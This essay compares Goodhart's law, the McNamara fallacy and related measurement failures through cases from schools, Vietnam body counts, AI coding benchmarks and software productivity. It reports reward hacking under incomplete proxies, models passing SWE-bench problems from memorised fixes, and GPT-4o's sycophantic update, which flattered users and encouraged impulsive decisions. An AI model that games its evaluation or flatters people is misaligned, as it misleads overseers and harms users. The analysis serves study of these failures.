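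Now suppose the district pays a fixed salary instead, and the teacher plans for only six hours, three on each subject. The value to her pupils is 3.46, still more than the 3.16 they got from ten hours with the bonus. The salary is better as long as she would plan for more than five hours without a bonus and divide them evenly. But the reading score would fall from 3.16 to 1.73, and a district that looked only at scores would think ending the bonus had been a serious mistake.

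Most teachers would still care somewhat about music even with a bonus for reading. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI and allows for this with a number λ, which represents how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives behaviour. If λ is 0.5 and reading counts as much in the reward as in the goal, the teacher spends eight hours on reading and two on music, and the value to pupils falls by only 5%. If λ is 0.9, she spends almost all her time on reading and the value falls to 3.46.

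Wang and Huang argue that any AI system trained on an incomplete evaluation will inevitably put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Their model is good reason to expect some neglect, but it could range from trivial to nearly complete. They also accept that effort on a measured quality sometimes improves an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

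### When the loss has no limit

The teacher can't spend less than zero hours on music, so her pupils can't lose more than 29%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when the loss could grow without limit.

In their model, a person tells a robot what to optimise. The person values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but scarce resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy covers only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot raises its proxy score step by step, as far as the resources allow.

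Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of these attributes a little, use the resources this frees to raise something in the proxy, and score higher. For the teacher, this means zero hours of music. They point out that this may not be a bad outcome. If an hour of reading were always worth more than an hour of music, ten hours of reading would be the best plan.

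Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy must eventually leave the person worse off than any level we choose. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typically the case when people value each increase in an attribute less as they get more of it. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

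The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first and later falls below where it began.

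The final loss is 29% again, because the teacher's hours and the squared amounts work the same way. The loss can't grow larger, since pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. An unlimited loss requires an attribute whose decline keeps freeing resources. For example, a factory might keep saving money by polluting a river long after the damage outweighs the extra profit.

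The theorem therefore depends heavily on its assumptions:

- The attributes compete for the same resources. A robot has no reason to cut something that costs it nothing.
- The robot optimises as far as it can. In the teacher's case, stopping at eight hours of reading would avoid most of the harm.
- Something outside the proxy can become very bad. Zero hours of music is a loss, but a limited one.
- The proxy never changes, however bad things get.

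### Protecting what the target leaves out

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot keep everything outside the proxy as it was. If the proxy also matches the person's preferences over the attributes it covers, any increase in the score is a real gain. A school does something similar when it reserves hours for music that cannot be used for reading. This is much harder for a robot, which would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The remedy also preserves a bad starting point, so a school with one hour of music would keep one hour.

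Another remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most given the current state of the world. When the teacher is spending eight hours on reading and two on music, another hour of music is worth more than another hour of reading, so the district could reward music for a while. Each proxy still leaves something out, but it can improve matters.

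This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, does not resist being redirected, and uses whatever it takes from other attributes to raise its score. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies would lead to the best possible state, but only under the difficult assumptions behind both.

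Changing the proxy also requires the person to know what every attribute is worth, including those the current proxy omits. A district that had stopped caring about music would never choose to reward it, however often it changed the proxy. The remedy works for someone who can't fit everything into one target but still knows the value of what the target leaves out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work between people. One teacher could earn a bonus for reading scores while another teaches music on a fixed salary, so neither has a reason to shift time from one subject to the other. Basic skills and creative thinking would be harder to separate this way because pupils often learn them in the same lesson.

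An employer can also give workers a stake in what it can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically earned no bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Unlike a manager with a large sales bonus, a franchisee also gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable over the years, so he has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. The contrast fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

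Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply both ideas to AI. Giving an AI system a full stake in the result would mean giving it people's real goals, which nobody knows how to do. Weakening the reward is easier. For example, developers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is difficult. They may need to reward speed less than they could, and in some cases leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

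They also explain why a person may need less protection from a bad contract than a robot does. A man hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in his path, even if his contract doesn't mention vases. He knows he might have to pay for the damage or lose his job, and he might feel guilty. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

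Adding the missing attribute to the target may not be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies with something missing. A proxy can also include everything people value but with the wrong trade-offs. If the teacher's reward includes music at a tenth of the weight of reading, she still spends about 9.9 hours on reading, and the value to her pupils is 3.46 instead of 4.47.

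Cross and colleagues studied proxies that always improve when one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. There are usually many such states, and people may like some far less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that every one of these states would result from optimising some proxy of this kind. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It could still end up serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

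The proof establishes only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Even so, someone who adds music to a score has to decide how much it should count. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) likewise treats absent and unbalanced dimensions as separate causes of failure in AI training and proposes a different fix for each.

### One fault or two?

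The district decided to leave music out when it designed the score, before anyone had a reason to push the score up. This isn't always a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers may leave things out of a reward because they don't think of everything, find that more detail would take too much time or money, don't know how to turn a quality into a reward, or plan to add the missing parts later.

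The district commits the McNamara fallacy if it then acts as though music had no value, for example by offering a large bonus for reading without asking how that will affect music. A district whose score also omits music, but which pays a fixed salary because it knows music matters, hasn't committed the fallacy.

The bonus also breaks the link between the reading score and the total value to pupils. Suppose that before the bonus, every teacher divided her time evenly between the two subjects, but some worked six hours and others eight or ten. The value to pupils was then always twice the reading score, so the score was a perfect guide to the teaching of both subjects. After the bonus, a teacher who scores 3.16 provides a value of only 3.16, not the 6.32 that the old relationship implies. The score still measures reading exactly but no longer tracks the whole goal, which is Goodhart's law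 even on the strict interpretation.

So omitting a dimension and drawing effort away from it are separate faults, though the second depends on the first. Many writers would call the teacher's case Goodhart's law, and they have a good argument. Wang and Huang use "Goodhart regime" for any shift of effort from qualities that an evaluation leaves out to those it covers. They reserve "Campbell regime" for systems that make their own work harder to evaluate. The teacher's case also counts as "strong" by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because spending all ten hours on one subject gives the lowest value of any division. This is true whatever the district thought about music.

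This broad usage draws attention to the pressure. It helps a district that values music highly to see that its bonus may still take resources away from music lessons, and to ask whether it could push less hard. Cross and colleagues favour this approach for AI, and suggest systems that choose from among the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the single best one.

Using two names makes it easier to see why a better reading test would not bring music back. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI training: checking a list of criteria more strictly reduced errors but could not protect qualities missing from the list. Having two names also makes it clear that removing the bonus may not be enough. A teacher who still values music will probably go back to teaching it once her pay no longer depends on reading. But if the head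 teacher no longer sees music as part of the school's purpose, he may well fill the spare hours with more reading.

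## Questions that tell the four apart, tried on two cases

When a measure and a goal come apart, one way to find the cause is to imagine changing a single thing and ask whether the trouble would go away. Four such changes separate the faults reasonably well:

- *The stakes test.* Suppose nobody gained or lost anything by the number. The teachers in Atlanta would have had no reason to alter answer sheets.
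- *The accuracy test.* Suppose the measure were never wrong about the thing it covers. A correct answer key would have solved the whole problem in Minnesota.
- *The weight test.* Suppose the people in charge gave the missing dimension its proper weight in their decisions, with or without a number for it. A head teacher who did this would keep music.
- *The cost test.* Suppose all data were equally cheap. The researchers who studied reading because they had ten years of scores would study the children's interests instead.

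The table gives the answers we should expect if only one fault is present.

| Fault | Nobody has a stake | The measure is error-free | The missing dimension gets its weight | All data are equally cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara fallacy | Stays | Stays | Goes | May go, if somebody then measures the dimension |
| Goodhart's law | Goes if people were chasing a reward; stays if selection or new rules broke the link | Goes if the measure's errors caused it | Goes if an omission caused it | Stays |
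| Campbell's law | Goes | False figures go; most distorted work stays | Cheating stays; some distorted work may go | Stays |
| Streetlight effect | Usually stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Measurement error | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |

One test is rarely enough to identify the problem. Accurate scores would have solved both problems, the misprinted key and the altered answer sheets, so the accuracy test doesn't distinguish them. The stakes test does, because the key would have been wrong even if nothing had depended on the exam.

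### Evidence to look for

Nobody can rerun the past with the stakes removed, so we have to use the closest evidence available. The most useful is a record from before the measure became a target, which shows whether the measure ever moved with the goal. But other changes often arrive with a target, as they did in Britain in 1971, so if the measure and the goal stop moving together at that point, that doesn't prove the target was the cause.

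It also helps to compare the figures with those of people who do the same work with less at stake. If their figures are just as wrong, fear and ambition are unlikely to be the cause. An independent count can show whether the numbers are false, but not whether the work has suffered.

To identify the McNamara fallacy, we need to know what the people in charge thought of what the measurements left out and how much time or money they gave it. To identify the streetlight effect, we need to know where the investigators expected to find the answer before they chose their data.

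### Counting bodies in Vietnam

The body count, which many people know as the standard example of the McNamara fallacy, began as an attempt to correct exaggerated figures. Campbell writes that early American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large and unverifiable. American officials replaced them with a stricter count of only the bodies that the enemy left on the battlefield. They were willing to miss some of the dead to get a figure that somebody could check.

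The military then used the body count to judge battalions and other units. According to Campbell, this created a new goal of having bodies to count, which competed with older goals such as controlling territory. Senior officers passed the pressure down to field commanders. Often it was also unclear who was a fighter, because people of both sexes and many ages took part in the guerrilla war.

Campbell linked this pressure to My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in 1968. He wrote that Lieutenant Calley, who took part, was getting bodies for the weekly report. But Campbell had no direct evidence of Calley's motives. Many units also faced the same pressure without committing a massacre, so the body count can be only part of the explanation.

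An invented example helps to separate the problems with a body count. Suppose a battalion reports 100 enemy dead, of whom 30 never existed, 20 were villagers and 50 were enemy soldiers. If the officers stopped inventing bodies, the figure would fall to 70. If they also counted only enemy soldiers, it would fall to 50, and the battalion would get no credit for killing villagers, which would remove one motive for doing it. The battalion would still have a reason to go looking for enemy soldiers instead of protecting a village. And nobody could learn from the figure of 50 whether the villagers supported the government.

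### Why the counts were too high

The best-known evidence of false counts comes from Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam. Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College, reports that 64% of them completed it and that 61% of those who did said body counts were "often inflated". (Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), has him saying "grossly exaggerated", but Jones takes his wording from a page of Kinnard's book.)

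That is about 68 generals. If all those who didn't reply had disagreed with them, the share would have been 39%, and if they had all agreed, 75%. Even the lower figure means a large minority of the Army's senior commanders distrusted the counts. But the survey doesn't show how large the exaggeration was, or how much of it was deliberate. Two units in thick jungle, for example, might count the same bodies twice by mistake.

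The generals' comments provide some evidence about motive. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one who wrote that "Many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Kinnard also remembered overhearing a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't getting harder to find.

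The stakes test suggests that Campbell's law explains at least some of the inflation. Comparing units whose commanders cared about the count with those whose commanders didn't would provide better evidence. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't care much, according to HistoryNet. If his division's reports were as inflated as other divisions', pressure from division commanders would look less important, though his officers might still have worried about what generals above him thought.

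Another of Kinnard's generals shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Such deaths are an example of the second half of Campbell's law, damage to the work itself. More accurate counts could have made the damage worse, because soldiers who have to check every body spend longer in dangerous places.

It is harder to say whether Goodhart's law applies in its strict form, because that requires the count to have tracked progress before the military began to judge units by it. The earlier estimates were too unreliable to provide a baseline. The count may also never have tracked progress well. In February 1966 Washington told General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, to wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put new men into the field. Progress towards that goal depended on both enemy losses and enemy recruitment. If the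 enemy lost 5,000 men in a month and recruited 6,000, its army would grow by 1,000, but even an accurate count of the 5,000 could look like success.

Many of the generals also doubted the *kill ratio*, which compares enemy deaths with American ones. Jones reports that 55% called it a misleading way to estimate progress. Like the body count, it leaves out the enemy's new recruits.

### Had the Army forgotten the villages?

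The military collected figures on villages and on opinion, through systems that included a Hamlet Evaluation System and a Pacification Attitude Analysis System. This conflicts with the popular story, in which the Army counted bodies and ignored the political struggle because it had no number for it. Daddis's dissertation *No Sure Victory* (2009), later a book, calls the idea that the Army simply used body counts an "inaccurate simplification". His *A Problem of Metrics* (2009) argues that the vast number of other reports the military produced don't support the claim that the body count was its main indicator.

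Washington also wanted the villages secured. At the same meeting in February 1966, it asked Westmoreland to increase the share of the population living in secure areas. He thought he had to wear down the enemy's forces before making any major effort to secure the population.

That autumn his forces launched Operation Attleboro, a search for an enemy division north-west of Saigon. It eventually involved 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions, and American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. On one day the Americans inflicted 170 casualties and had one man killed and 23 wounded. The general in charge was very satisfied. Daddis thinks the operation's gains were short-lived, and that the Americans overlooked how much of the Viet Cong's power came from its political organisation in the villages.

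Even if every casualty figure from Attleboro was correct, the Army would still have neglected that political organisation, so more accurate figures would not have solved the problem. If Westmoreland had given village politics more weight, he might have used some of those battalions differently. This fits the McNamara fallacy but doesn't prove it, because a commander can neglect something for other reasons. Daddis points to officers' experience in the Second World War and Korea, which had taught them to destroy the enemy's army first. Westmoreland may have thought that the villages mattered but could wait.

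McNamara's own position was also more complicated than the name of the fallacy suggests. At a White House meeting in December 1965, President Johnson asked him whether it was true that nothing they did militarily would make victory certain. McNamara said it was, and that they had been too optimistic. He had evidently not reached the last of Yankelovich's steps, which is to say that what can't be measured doesn't exist.

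Part of the difficulty was that the goal was vague. In Kinnard's survey, 68% of the generals said the war's objectives were fuzzy or less clear than they might have been. People who disagree about the goal will also disagree about what a measure leaves out.

The case for the streetlight effect is weaker. OUPblog, introducing an interview with Daddis, writes that McNamara's analysts emphasised body counts and other countable things over vaguer signs of morale and support. If they expected to find the answer in morale but studied bodies because that was easier, they made the drunk's mistake. But bodies in a jungle were not easy to count, and the military also paid for data on villages. Commanders in the Second World War could follow progress on a map, but Vietnam had no clear front lines, so officers had to find another measure. Data on opinion that was easier to collect would probably have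 helped them. But a commander who believed he had to destroy the enemy's army first might well have kept counting bodies.

### A company that asked for twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes the changes part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

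The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase, since other things at the company also changed. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the effect of starting to use AI.

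Anyone who knows Strathern's version of Goodhart's law would suspect that the engineers had found a way to raise the number without doing more work. He and colleagues checked for this in four ways:

- *Timing.* The whole company had the same target from the same day, including developers who didn't use AI. Output rose by only about 10% after that date, apart from the effect of AI. Most of the gain came after each developer started using AI, and it grew over the following months.
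- *Size.* Developers who split their work to raise the count would submit smaller pull requests. The median one grew from 35 lines to 61.
- *Type.* At the level of AI use in April 2026, new features had risen 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra work was therefore not mostly routine maintenance.
- *Hours.* Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

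On the stakes test, most of the increase would probably have happened without the target if developers had still taken up AI. Crude gaming is an unlikely explanation. Subtler gaming is harder to rule out, because developers might start padding their work when they get a tool that makes padding easy. AI-written code may also be wordier. Lines per pull request rose while the number of files in each stayed the same, and nobody measured how much the extra lines achieved.

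The accuracy test is easier to apply, because GitHub, where the company stores its code, already counts merged pull requests almost perfectly. The records of who used AI were less reliable. Of the 113 developers who appeared never to have used it, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. When the researchers reclassified them and corrected some other developers' start dates, the estimated effect of AI grew. Ordinary measurement error had made AI look less useful than it was.

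### Less human review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The company's target reflected none of this. It left out human scrutiny, which the company could easily have measured from its own records. We can't tell from the figures whether its managers committed the McNamara fallacy. They may have stopped thinking about human review because it wasn't in the target, or decided that AI reviewers were good enough for most changes. Their emails and minutes would be better evidence of their reasoning than pull request counts.

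Quality did not drop sharply. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. These are useful second measures because nobody had set a target for them. But they miss undiscovered bugs and code that works today but will be hard to change in two years. The merge rate is also a weaker sign of quality when reviewers approve more work without comment.

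Would human review recover if the company dropped its target? Some evidence suggests it might not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and were not subject to this company's mandate. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may be responsible for it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Large volumes of AI-written code seem able to reduce human review without a company target, though these developers may have been under other kinds of pressure.

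### More code, a few more releases

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured both how much code developers wrote and how much they released. It used data on more than 100,000 developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and comparing their later output. Adopting every kind of tool raised the number of commits (the small batches of changes that developers record as they work) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (versions ready for others to use) by 30%.

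The 180% includes work by agents that run on their own and cannot release software. Without them, commits rose about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%. Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits per release and now makes about 185. A manager who still used the old ratio to estimate releases from commits would overestimate them by about 85%, even if nobody had tried to impress the manager.

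Demirer and colleagues think that the gains shrink because people still have to do part of the work at each stage, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. If human effort stays the same, the values that best fit their data imply

Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where *X* is how many times more work arrives from the previous stage and *Y* is how many times more the stage produces. However large *X* becomes, *Y* never exceeds about 1.6.

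The earliest AI tools, which only completed lines of code as people typed, raised the number of lines by 228%, so *X* is 3.28. The formula then gives a 55% rise in the number of files developers worked on, and the researchers observed 51%. Repeating the calculation through the remaining stages gives 9% more releases, compared with an observed 10%. The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to match these figures, which makes the close fit less impressive. The formula underestimates the increases from newer tools that work alongside the developer, probably because those tools also help with later stages.

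On this explanation, commits became a worse guide to releases because AI changed how people produce software. That could happen without a target, cheating or neglect, so Goodhart's law in its strict form doesn't apply unless somebody was also optimising commits. A company that started rewarding commits now would have Goodhart's problem as well.

People did not use noticeably more new software either. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. MIT Sloan also emphasised, when it reported the study in September 2026, that downloads and reviews had not risen to match.

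Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. The additional apps may be worse, or they may be as good as earlier ones but hard to find among so many others. It would resemble the streetlight effect if developers were building whatever AI makes easy while knowing that users need something else. Download figures can't establish this, because they don't show what the developers knew or what else they could have built.

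The company that doubled its pull requests sells its software to other businesses, and the app-store figures don't cover such products, so the two studies together don't show that it produced software nobody wanted. To find out whether its customers gained anything, the company would have to look at which of their problems the new code solved. He and colleagues didn't have records of that.

### Are these only different names?

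A sceptic could reply that this is just an argument about words, since in each case people relied on a number that was not quite what they wanted, and "Goodhart's law" is a good enough name for that. He and colleagues use the term this way when they advise companies to pair a target with other signals, which is sensible advice whatever we call the problem.

Sometimes the sceptic is right. In Texarkana, for example, we would expect the contractors to stop teaching the answers if the district no longer paid them for higher scores, whether we applied Goodhart's law or Campbell's. A district that only wanted to know whether to change the contract would have gained nothing by choosing between the two laws.

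The choice of name matters when different names lead us to expect different results. Suppose the software company drops its target next year but keeps its AI tools. If pressure to merge more code caused the fall in human review, reviewers should start to read more carefully again. If the amount of code caused it, the review rate will stay low until the company finds more reviewers or accepts fewer pull requests. A manager who called both causes Goodhart's law would still have to find out which one had reduced review before deciding what to do.

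The tests are much less decisive when nobody can make the change or find a good comparison. Most of the answers about Vietnam depend on generals' memories and historians' judgements, and another historian could reasonably explain Westmoreland's neglect of the villages differently.

A case can have more than one fault. An officer in Vietnam could exaggerate his body count, send men into danger to find bodies and neglect the villages, all in the same week. Independent inspectors might have stopped the exaggeration, but they would not have made him pay more attention to the villages.

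## When a better proxy is the wrong remedy: omitted dimensions in AI

From August 2024, AI companies used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. It had three faults. Some of its tests rejected code that worked, models had seen some of the answers during training, and the score didn't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Better tests fix the first fault and new problems fix the second, but the score would still omit the maintainers' judgment.

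The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is an *issue* (a report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer has since resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes every test without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the change resolves the issue, and others check that everything else still works. Many of the problems had unclear descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them. The best 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

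### Tests that rejected working code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model that chose a different name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics program, but the original developer had fixed three bugs and written tests for all of them. The remaining seven had other flaws.

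The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. Unfair tests can make a problem look hard, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362. But even if those are all sound, 82 out of 500 is 16.4%, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Someone who saw progress slowing might have blamed the models for a limit set by the tests.

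This is measurement error, like the misprinted answer key in Minnesota, and engineers can correct the tests.

### Answers the models had already seen

The projects' code is public, which created a separate problem of contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model produced from memory the approximate software version that had introduced the setting.

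OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and two rival models, from Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. This shows they had seen some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI says it also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely.

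The remedy here is to write new problems or keep the existing ones hidden. Correcting the tests would not help, because a model that has memorized the original fix will pass the corrected tests too.

The two faults push the score in opposite directions. Suppose a model can write working code for 70 problems out of 100. Bad tests reject 10 of its solutions, but it passes 10 other problems from memory, so its score is 70, which is right only because the errors cancel. If we correct only the tests, the score rises to 80, and if we replace only the problems it remembers, the score falls to 60. If we do both, the score is 70 without either error. But if maintainers would accept only half of the working solutions, just 35 are ready to use, and neither repair changes that number.

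### The replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This lower range may not contradict OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose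 tests were too lenient.

Those lenient tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, and the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

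OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. That should help, since many of the flaws came from reusing tests written to check one change. Developers who write a problem and its tests together can make sure they match.

### Would anyone merge the code?

METR, the organisation that estimates models' time horizons, has twice compared automatic tests with human review. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that every attempt needed substantial extra work before a project could merge it.

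Four of those 15 changes had passed all the tests. Only one had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole job.

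One of the four was a function for cutting out part of a text without splitting an emoji in half. It worked as well as the human version, but the agent had rewritten something the project already had, and the agent's documentation and tests were inadequate. A harder test of whether the function worked would not have revealed these problems.

Four changes are too few to estimate reliably how often such changes are good enough to merge. Even if half were, METR would have had a one in 16 chance of finding none among four. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

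METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 issues and came from five models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 so that strict or inconsistent reviewing would not make the models look worse.

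The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the issues, while maintainers would have accepted their changes on 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

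The difference also affects time-horizon estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers the large gap reliable but the exact figures less so, because few of the tasks are long.

The maintainers' reasons show that the gap has more than one cause. They rejected some changes because the code didn't resolve the issue or broke something else. This is measurement error again, and better tests could catch it. They rejected others for poor code quality, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

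Passing more tests doesn't guarantee that maintainers will accept more of a model's code. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers still rejected these solutions for code quality, so the acceptance rate hardly moved. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. A quality that a benchmark omits can therefore still improve, but someone who follows only the benchmark won't see it.

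METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections, and the newest model in the study is a year old. On the other hand, METR made the agents' task easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study.

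| Fault in SWE-bench Verified | Effect on the score | Repair | What the repair leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject working code | Too low | Correct the tests | Models can still pass from memory |
| Models have seen the answers | Too high | Write new problems or hide them | The new tests may have flaws of their own |
| Nothing in the score reflects code quality | None, since the score covers only whether code works | Ask maintainers, and act on their answers | Maintainers disagree, and their time is expensive |

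### The update that flattered people

On 28 April 2025, three days after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Both are a company's descriptions of its own mistake, and OpenAI published no data with them.

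OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

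This part of the story is an example of Goodhart's law, because users' approval was a reasonable guide to the quality of an answer until training optimized for it more strongly. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, programming and conversation, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

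The trial with users was a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, which are one of the things it measures in such trials. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

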